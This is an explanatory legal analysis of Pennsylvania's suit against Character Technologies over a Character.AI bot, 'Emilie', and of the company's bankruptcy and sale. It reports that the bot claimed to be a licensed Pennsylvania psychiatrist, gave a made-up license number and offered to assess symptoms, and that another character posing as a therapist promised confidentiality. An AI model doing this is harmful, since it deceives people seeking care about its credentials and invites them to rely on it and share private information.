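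Legislators amended the bill in May 2026. The new version, S7263A, drops private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Dechert. A company couldn't escape liability by telling users they were talking to a chatbot. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) also applies only to listed professions, including medicine.

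The New York bill isn't law. Dechert reported that the Senate passed it on May 26, but the history in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows only an amendment that day. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and the history shows no vote to pass it. On June 1, the Assembly's version reached the last stage before a vote. Both versions will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature acts.

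## What defenses does the company have?

Character Technologies has publicly argued that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. It could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, or the right to free speech. And it could object that a state investigator prompted Emilie to claim it was licensed. The company doesn't seem to have raised these last three defenses publicly in the Pennsylvania case.

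### What the company has said

A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company doesn't comment on pending litigation, but described its safety measures. In the fullest version of the statement, published by Engadget, the company says its characters are created by users and are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying." It says "prominent disclaimers in every chat" remind users that a character isn't a real person and that they should treat everything it says as fiction. It says it also warns users not to rely on characters for "any type of professional advice."

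The company's statement only summarizes the notices, and nobody seems to have published the screen the investigator saw. The company says the fiction notice appears in every chat but doesn't say where the warning about professional advice appears, so Emilie's chat may not have had that warning.

The statement also doesn't mention any rule against characters that pose as doctors. If the company had such a rule in spring 2026, it could argue that Emilie's maker broke the rule. The state could then ask why a search for "psychiatry" still brought up many characters.

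The notice attached to the petition gave the company thirty days from service to file its defenses or objections. The chief counsel of the Pennsylvania Department of State certified that she served the petition on May 1, so a response was due around the start of June. No answer or objections from the company have been found in public accounts of the case.

The law firm Dechert says the company also argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. Dechert doesn't cite a filing, and the company's statement to the press doesn't mention reliance, so the firm's lawyers may have extrapolated this argument from the statement.

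### Does it matter that users were told it was fiction?

Reliance matters most when someone wants compensation for being misled. Pennsylvania wants only a court order, which it can get without showing that anyone was injured. The argument Dechert describes is therefore irrelevant here, because the state could win even if every user knew that Emilie was software.

The company's stronger argument from its disclaimers is that they change what Emilie's words meant. An actor playing a doctor in a school play doesn't "hold forth" as a doctor, because the audience knows it's a play. If a notice in the chat labels everything as fiction, Emilie's statement "I actually am licensed in PA" is likewise a line of dialogue.

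The role-playing setting supports this argument. Derek Leben, who teaches AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that Character.AI may raise different ethical questions from ChatGPT or Claude because it markets itself as a role-playing site. The investigator had made a persona there and picked a character whose description cast him as its patient.

The state can answer that the investigator then asked about the real world. Pennsylvania has a real register of doctors, and a person who asks whether a psychiatrist is licensed there may well want a true answer. Emilie's specific answer also contradicted the notice, which is general and the same in every chat.

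The company knows that some users get confused. In a complaint filed in January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General cites one of the company's help pages about characters that start speaking as if they were "a real person behind the keyboard." The company presumably wrote the page because users kept asking. The page also helps the company's defense a little, because it gave worried users an explanation.

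The fiction notice, as the company describes it, also has a gap. A user could accept that Emilie isn't a person and still believe that Pennsylvania had approved the program to assess patients. AI products do get various official approvals, and few people know that the state doesn't license chatbots. The warning about professional advice would address this misunderstanding better, if Emilie's chat had one.

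Lawyers writing for Data Privacy and Security Insider think disclaimers may not be enough when a product lets bots claim credentials, offer assessments or present fake license numbers. Pennsylvania's Act, unlike New York's pending chatbot bill, doesn't rule out disclaimers as a defense, so the company could argue that its own should count. But the Act has no exception for fiction either, so a judge would have to decide what "hold forth" means when a bot's claim to be licensed appears on the same screen as a disclaimer.

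A reasonable adult who read the disclaimer would probably realize that Emilie wasn't a human psychiatrist. The disclaimer is therefore a fairly good defense for the title "Doctor of psychiatry," but a poor one for the license number, which adds little to a story and mainly serves to convince someone that the license is real.

### Who wrote the license number?

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its main provision bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider." If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can generally sue that person but not Facebook. The law also overrides inconsistent state laws, so it can protect a company from state agencies as well as private plaintiffs.

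To get Section 230 protection, a company must show that it is an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information came from someone else. A Massachusetts court set out this test in a case described in Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Character Technologies would easily meet the first requirement. It could probably meet the second too, since Pennsylvania is trying to hold it responsible for a character's words.

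The third requirement is the difficult one because Emilie's words came from at least two sources. If a user wrote Emilie's description, Section 230 should protect the company for displaying it, much as it protects Facebook for displaying a user's post. But the license claim and the license number probably came from the model. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it, so the company would have to argue that it had no part in creating or developing its own model's output.

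Two rulings from March 2026 show how much this can matter. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, issued both on the same day, in cases about fraudulent investment ads on Facebook. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares them.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230, because the scammers alone had chosen the illegal content and Meta's tools for distributing it were neutral. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the ads' text and made some of their images. Seeborg let that case continue. He wrote that the tool wouldn't have produced the language without the scammers' input, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta."

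On this reasoning, listing Emilie in the results for "psychiatry" resembles *Suddeth*, and telling the investigator that it had a Pennsylvania license resembles *Bouck*. Emilie may be a clearer case than *Bouck*, because the scammers told Meta's tool what they wanted to promise, whereas a maker who wrote only "Doctor of psychiatry" would not have given the model a license, a state or a license number.

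Goldman thinks *Bouck* may mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies word for word from its sources or the user. In that case, the company would have a much better defense if the user who made Emilie had typed the number PS306189 into the character's settings, because the number would then be the user's content. That seems unlikely, but the company could check its records. The state apparently can't check without the company's help.

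*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. Seeborg was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so he took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. A Pennsylvania court doesn't have to follow him. He also dismissed *Bouck* in June. The plaintiffs had gotten past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false ads, but that argument made the suit about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law.

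Pennsylvania doesn't face an obvious problem of that kind, because showing that the company wrote the license claim would get the state past Section 230 and also strengthen its argument that the company itself held forth as authorized to practice.

The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that Section 230 covers generative AI, citing cases in which courts treated algorithms as content-neutral. In one, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Twitter wasn't liable for recommending ISIS content, because its algorithm recommended users' posts regardless of what they said. Character Technologies could similarly describe its model as a neutral tool that turns any user's character idea into dialogue. But Twitter's algorithm delivered posts that other people had written, while Character Technologies' own model generated Emilie's answer.

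Leben told AP that AI companies increasingly defend themselves by saying they only provide information available elsewhere on the internet. This defense could work for the symptoms of depression, which are on thousands of health websites, but it can't work for Emilie's license, which didn't exist and so couldn't have come from another website.

Character.AI may doubt that Section 230 would protect it. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the company had tried several defenses against a Florida mother's suit over her son's death, but not Section 230. He took this as a sign that some AI companies doubt that defense would work for chatbots. He may be right, though a company can leave out an argument for tactical reasons and use it in a later case.

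Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that former congressman Chris Cox, who coauthored Section 230, also thinks it doesn't protect the companies behind chatbots. Cox's opinion doesn't bind a court. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley sponsored a bill to exclude generative AI from the law's protection. The company could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the law already excluded generative AI, although legislators often propose bills just to remove doubt.

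Other recent decisions mostly favor the state. *Section 230 in an AI World*, an article summarized in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 at the start of a case. In August the federal appeals court for the western states held that the law gives companies a defense against liability but not immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* calls this a "huge deal" because the law's main benefit had been ending weak cases early.

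The federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania had already gone further in 2024, when it ruled in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. State judges don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, Section 230 might not protect even Emilie's place in the search results.

Germany has no Section 230, but a Munich court has faced the same question about authorship. It ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through its AI search summaries. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, the court reasoned that the summaries were Google's own content because they drew connections that none of the linked sources made.

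### Is Emilie's answer free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech. A court has to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, and if so, whose speech it is, before the amendment can protect Emilie's answer.

Character Technologies has already argued this point in the Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss most of the suit. She allowed the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices to proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

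The company had compared its characters to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech. She wanted the company to explain why words strung together by a language model are expressive in the way those media are. But she allowed the company to argue on behalf of its users, who have their own right to receive speech.

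In *Garcia*, Conway left open whether chatbots have free speech protection, though people sometimes cite the case as ruling that they have none. She could have changed her mind once she had more evidence. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, she also declined to resolve defenses based on treating the companies as publishers. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and heise's *Can a chatbot pose as a doctor?* notes that the central legal question stayed unresolved.

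Parties in other cases are still disputing the First Amendment defense. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

If a Pennsylvania court did treat Emilie's replies as speech, it would next have to decide how much protection they get. The most important case is the US Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), decided a month before Pennsylvania sued. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado whose therapy consisted only of talking, challenged a state law that barred her from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment that happened to involve words.

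The Court ruled for Chiles, 8 to 1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment, and that professionals have much the same free speech rights as everyone else. Colorado's law also let counselors express one view of a client's identity but not the opposite view, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

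The first part of that reasoning could help Character Technologies, because Emilie only produced words, which Pennsylvania calls the practice of medicine. *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) predicts that the decision will affect challenges to other laws on medical practice. *Conversion therapy and professional speech* (Chemerinsky, 2026) warns that the decision, if courts follow it, could endanger countless ways governments regulate professionals. An order that stopped characters from discussing depression would be directly open to a challenge based on the decision.

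Claiming to have a license is different from giving advice. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications a person needs before practicing, which is what Pennsylvania is enforcing here. A ban on false license claims also doesn't favor one side of a debate. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law that restricts a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question." Colorado conceded that life coaches without a license could lawfully give the advice Chiles wanted to give. So *Chiles* may protect someone who gives advice without a license, but it doesn't follow that they can claim to have one.

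The company might do better with an older case, *United States v. Alvarez*, in which a man had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected by the First Amendment. The company could argue that Emilie's claim to be licensed was the same kind of empty boast, made to someone using the site for free.

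Pennsylvania could answer that fraud has never had this protection and that Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist to a person it had just offered to assess. But fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and there is little evidence of one in Emilie's case, so the state would probably be safer relying on the long history of licensing doctors.

An actor who plays a psychiatrist on television can say "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania", and no licensing board could stop the actor. The viewers aren't the actor's patients and can't ask for an appointment. But suppose a sick viewer met the actor in the street, described their symptoms and asked whether the license was real. If the actor said yes and gave a license number, it would no longer matter much that the line came from a script.

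Emilie's conversation had features of both situations. It took place on a site for fiction, but Emilie was answering one person who had described symptoms and asked for help. The state's case is harder to make because the program can't easily tell a patient from someone playing one, and the investigator was playing one. But the company offers the same character to both, which complicates its defense.

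### Does it matter that the investigator asked?

The Inquirer described the investigator as "roleplaying," and the petition doesn't suggest he was really depressed. He knew he was typing to software, and he brought up medication and Pennsylvania himself. So the company could argue that nobody was deceived and that the state created the violation it is suing over.

Officials often test businesses by posing as customers. A liquor inspector who buys a drink in an unlicensed bar knows that the bar has no license, but the sale is still illegal. Pennsylvania likewise doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled. Entrapment is a defense to criminal charges, and the state's suit is civil. Even in a criminal case, the defense usually requires that officials pushed someone into a crime rather than just gave them the chance to commit it.

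As far as the petition shows, the investigator didn't push Emilie very hard. Emilie brought up an assessment before he asked about medication or licenses, and an honest character could have answered no to those questions.

The investigator could have supplied much of Emilie's answer through a leading question or a detailed persona, whereas an undercover customer at a bar gets the same drink as everyone else. If the case goes forward, the company can demand the investigator's unpublished messages and persona, and it may have its own copy.

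Google made a similar argument when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it for defamation in Delaware over chatbot answers that falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. According to Particle News, Google replied that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce the false answers, hadn't disclosed his prompts and hadn't identified anyone who believed the answers.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026. She called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents and left the novel questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Google may still win on those questions.

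Even if it does, Character Technologies would have a harder time. Defamation is about damage to a person's reputation, so it matters whether anyone believed the false statement. Pennsylvania's claim doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the chatbot. The investigator also used the public website, as any patient could have, rather than a tool for developers.

The objection is more useful for limiting what the state can prove from the test. The petition documents only one conversation, so the company could argue that any order should be narrow, or that the court has no reason to hurry.

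### A narrow order and a broad one

How well these defenses work depends on what the state wants the court to forbid, which the petition leaves vague. The Shapiro Administration said it wanted to stop bots from "posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice." Lawyers writing in the National Law Review read the suit as an attempt to bar characters that "purport to be health care professionals." The petition uses that phrase in its background on the platform, not in its request to the court.

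None of the four defenses looks strong against an order that only required the company to stop its characters from claiming a Pennsylvania medical license or giving a number for one. The disclaimers don't make the claim any less false, and the company's own model probably wrote it. A free speech challenge would have to overcome the states' long-accepted power to decide who may call themselves a licensed doctor. The investigator's questions don't change what Emilie answered. The company would probably do better to argue that the Act doesn't cover it because Emilie, not Character Technologies, claimed to be a doctor.

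A ban on every character with a doctor's title would be much easier for the company to fight. A court that applied strict free speech rules would ask why a narrower order, such as one requiring prominent disclaimers, wasn't enough. Section 230 would also help the company, because users write most of the names and descriptions that such a ban would target. The state's evidence for the ban would be a single conversation.

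Even professional titles are open to challenge after *Chiles*. CIR, a nonprofit law firm, is using the decision to challenge a Louisiana law that stops licensed counselors from describing their work as "psychological." The counselors say the word is accurate, whereas Emilie's title was false, but a win for them could make courts more skeptical of title rules. The technology industry group NetChoice has gone further, calling *Chiles* a "direct warning" to states that want to prohibit certain AI outputs or require disclosures.

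Required disclosures can also fail in court. In 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made unlicensed pregnancy centers post a notice that they were unlicensed. The Court still allows some requirements to disclose plain facts in commercial speech, and "this chatbot is not a licensed doctor" is a plain fact. But a judge could avoid the issue by forbidding the false claim of a license without requiring a notice.

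The outcome is hardest to predict for an order somewhere in between, such as one that let characters be doctors but stopped them from offering to assess users' real symptoms. That order would address the part of Emilie's conversation most likely to hurt a sick person, but it would also restrict what a character can say about health, and *Chiles* gives the company its best argument against that kind of restriction.

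## What has happened to the suit and to Character.AI since May 2026?

No court seems to have ruled on Pennsylvania's suit. A search on December 6, 2026 found no answer to the complaint from Character Technologies, no hearing, no order and no settlement. The company has gone bankrupt and chosen a buyer for Character.AI, so the platform may have a new owner before a judge decides the case.

### The case in the Commonwealth Court

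The chief counsel of the Pennsylvania Department of State served the petition by certified mail to the company's office, and by certified mail and personal service on the Delaware firm that accepts legal papers for it. The company would therefore have a hard time arguing that it didn't know about the suit.

If the company missed its deadline around the start of June, the court could enter a default judgment against it, but that would probably have made the news. More likely, the company's lawyers filed a response that nobody reported, or the two sides agreed to more time, which is common in civil cases.

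Later accounts also suggest that the case hasn't moved far. In early June, White described the suit without mentioning a hearing or a ruling, and a Department spokesperson declined to discuss potential investigations or litigation. In October, a group of state attorneys general described the suit to the bankruptcy court as an action "alleging" that a character had posed as a doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They would have had good reason to mention an order if the State Board of Medicine had won one by then.

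The legislature was slow too. In March, the state Senate passed a bill that would require chatbots to frequently remind users that they aren't talking to a person. When White wrote in June, a House committee had held the bill for about three months without voting on it.

### Is Emilie still on the site?

Nobody seems to have reported whether Emilie is still on Character.AI. The last public record of it is the interaction count from April 17. Once the state sued, Character Technologies had a reason to take Emilie down and could have done so quickly. It also had a reason to keep a copy of the character's settings and the investigator's chat, since both are evidence.

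Pennsylvania is asking for an order against the company, so deleting Emilie wouldn't give the state everything it wants, although Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to "shut down a chatbot." Courts are also reluctant to drop a case just because the defendant stopped after being sued, since the defendant could start again. On Character.AI, a user could make another psychiatrist chatbot in less than a minute.

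There is slightly more evidence about similar characters. In October the Illinois Attorney General said in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that some of the platform's characters "present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors." Nguyen (2026) used nearly the same words for Oregon in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*. The two states were part of one coalition, so this is a single statement, and it may rest on tests from months earlier. Still, it suggests the company hadn't removed such characters as a group.

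The company announced other safety changes in 2026. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, lists help for users who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. None of these would stop a character from claiming a medical license.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells what it owns. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive also cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," CBS News reported. Pennsylvania's suit was one of the legal problems but probably wasn't expensive, since the state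 hadn't asked for money.

The company is selling its assets in two parts. Disney made the opening bid for one, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. Disney would get technology but wouldn't run the app or its characters.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a contract for the other part, the platform itself, on November 16. The first offer was $10 million. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a court-ordered privacy expert objected to making Smirks and Pangs the lead bidder. According to Giella, they withdrew their objections once they learned that the money came from Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

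Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration," according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license at the opening price. Immersive Holdings, a backup bidder, can buy the platform if the Smirks and Pangs deal falls through.

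Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both sales. The hearing was moved from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

The company says users will keep their "accounts, characters and chat histories," although under-18s' accounts won't transfer. So if Emilie is still on the platform, it will presumably go to Smirks and Pangs. The company's record of the investigator's chat, which is the best evidence in the case, may go too. Both sides might then have to ask the new owner for it.

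### Does the bankruptcy stop Pennsylvania's suit?

Bankruptcy probably doesn't stop Pennsylvania's suit, although federal law immediately halts most lawsuits against a company when it files. This automatic stay keeps creditors from racing each other to court and gives the company time to deal with its debts in one place. A family suing Character Technologies for damages would normally have to stop and make its claim in the bankruptcy case.

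The law makes an exception for governments enforcing their "police and regulatory power," which includes protecting public health and safety. A government can start or continue such a case and enforce the resulting order, but it can't use the exception to collect a money judgment. Otherwise a state could get paid ahead of other creditors just by calling its claim regulatory.

Pennsylvania's suit fits the exception well because the Board is enforcing a law that protects patients and isn't competing with the company's creditors for money.

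Character Technologies could object that obeying an order would cost money, because it would have to find the doctor characters and change how the model answers questions about licenses. A Pennsylvania coal company made a similar argument in *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources*. The state had asked the Commonwealth Court to make the bankrupt company repair land it had mined, and a bankruptcy judge blocked the state from going ahead. In 1984 the federal appeals court for the region reversed that decision, holding that an order to fix a continuing problem isn't a money judgment just because it is expensive to obey.

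The decision is especially useful to Pennsylvania because the same appeals court covers Delaware, so Judge Shannon has to follow it. He could still use his general powers to pause the suit if it seriously threatened the bankruptcy, but he is unlikely to do that over a request to stop false license claims. The stay doesn't explain why nothing seems to have happened between May and October, because it began only when the company filed for bankruptcy.

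The Kentucky Attorney General's suit, filed on January 8, names Character.AI and its two founders as defendants. No ruling in that case has turned up either.

Kentucky is enforcing consumer protection law, so its case against the company can probably continue despite the stay. If it won a financial penalty, it would have to try to collect through the bankruptcy like other creditors. The stay doesn't ordinarily protect the founders, who haven't filed for bankruptcy. Pennsylvania sued only the company, so it has nobody else to pursue if the company sells the platform and shuts down.

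### What the attorneys general want from a buyer

On October 14, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia, including Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, filed a notice with the bankruptcy court. The notice lists problems they want any sale to address and reserves their right to object or sue later, but it doesn't formally object to a sale.

Several states began investigating the company after the 2024 suit over a Florida boy's death. According to Bot Mutiny, the notice says they found possible violations, including chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and cites Pennsylvania's suit. No court has tested these findings, and Pennsylvania's suit is itself an allegation. The states tried to negotiate terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it went bankrupt.

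The notice sets nine conditions for a buyer. The one closest to Emilie's case is that the buyer remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Another would end misleading claims about whether characters are human. The rest cover:

- checking users' ages without relying only on the birthdate they enter
- restricting minors' open-ended chats
- safeguards for users in crisis
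- a privacy program
- letting users opt out of targeted advertising across devices
- limiting the use of chats to train models
- letting all users delete their data before a sale

The condition on doctors doesn't specify whether a title alone is enough to get a character removed or whether the character must also claim a real license. A buyer would want to know which the states mean before agreeing.

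So far nobody seems to have made these conditions binding. The company filed a 48-page standard contract for buyers on November 5, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that it contained none of the nine. Under the contract, investigations by attorneys general also wouldn't count as a "material adverse effect," its term for a serious problem with what the buyer is getting. The standard contract left most of the risk from regulators with the buyer, though the final contract with Smirks and Pangs may differ.

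By late November, 41 states and the District had joined the effort, arguing mostly about data. They warned that the company was selling the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and that a buyer wouldn't have to honor requests to delete them. Judge Shannon had indicated in October that he would overrule their objections to the rules for the sale. But at their urging, the court ordered the appointment of the privacy expert, known as a consumer privacy ombudsman.

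The dispute over data is also partly about chatbots that pose as professionals. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a test conversation from the states' notice in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me." Real therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality, so a user who believed the character was licensed had good reason to believe the promise, and may have shared information that Smirks and Pangs will soon own.

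The states could still get some of what they want by bargaining. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, several states agreed not to oppose its sale in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A similar deal could require Character.AI's buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to remove doctor characters without a court deciding whether they break the law. The buyer has said only that it is committed to Character.AI's existing safety and privacy standards, which Character.AI believed it was meeting when Emilie claimed to be licensed.

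### Would an order against the company bind the new owner?

A court order in the suit probably wouldn't automatically bind Smirks and Pangs, which isn't a party. Such an order generally binds the parties, their employees and people who knowingly help them disobey it. Courts sometimes extend an order to a company that takes over the business, especially if it knew about the case when it bought the business. Smirks and Pangs could hardly claim it didn't know, since the states' notice described the suit a month before the company signed its contract.

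The terms of the sale make this harder. The company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy courts approve such terms because buyers pay more when they don't inherit the seller's liabilities. Smirks and Pangs could argue that the sale frees it from Pennsylvania's claim over Emilie.

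States have tried to limit these terms before. In 2025 a group of them asked a Texas bankruptcy judge to let consumer protection claims survive the sale of a solar lender's assets (Cameron, 2025, *States Want Consumer Claims Saved In Solar Mosaic Sale*). The survival of claims matters most to consumers who are owed money. Pennsylvania isn't seeking money, so it would lose less if its old claim ended with the sale.

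A "free and clear" sale also doesn't let a buyer break the law afterward. If one of the platform's characters tells someone in Harrisburg in January that it is a licensed psychiatrist, Pennsylvania can sue Smirks and Pangs over that conversation. Sale orders often state that they don't limit a government's power to regulate the new owner.

The bigger risk for the state is that the sale will make its current suit pointless. Once the sale closes, Character Technologies won't have a chatbot platform, and a judge may see no reason to order it to stop practicing medicine through one. The state could ask to add Smirks and Pangs to the case, but the new owner would answer that it wasn't running the platform when the investigator talked with Emilie. It might be simpler for the investigator to return to the site, search for "psychiatry" and ask another character whether it is licensed in Pennsylvania.
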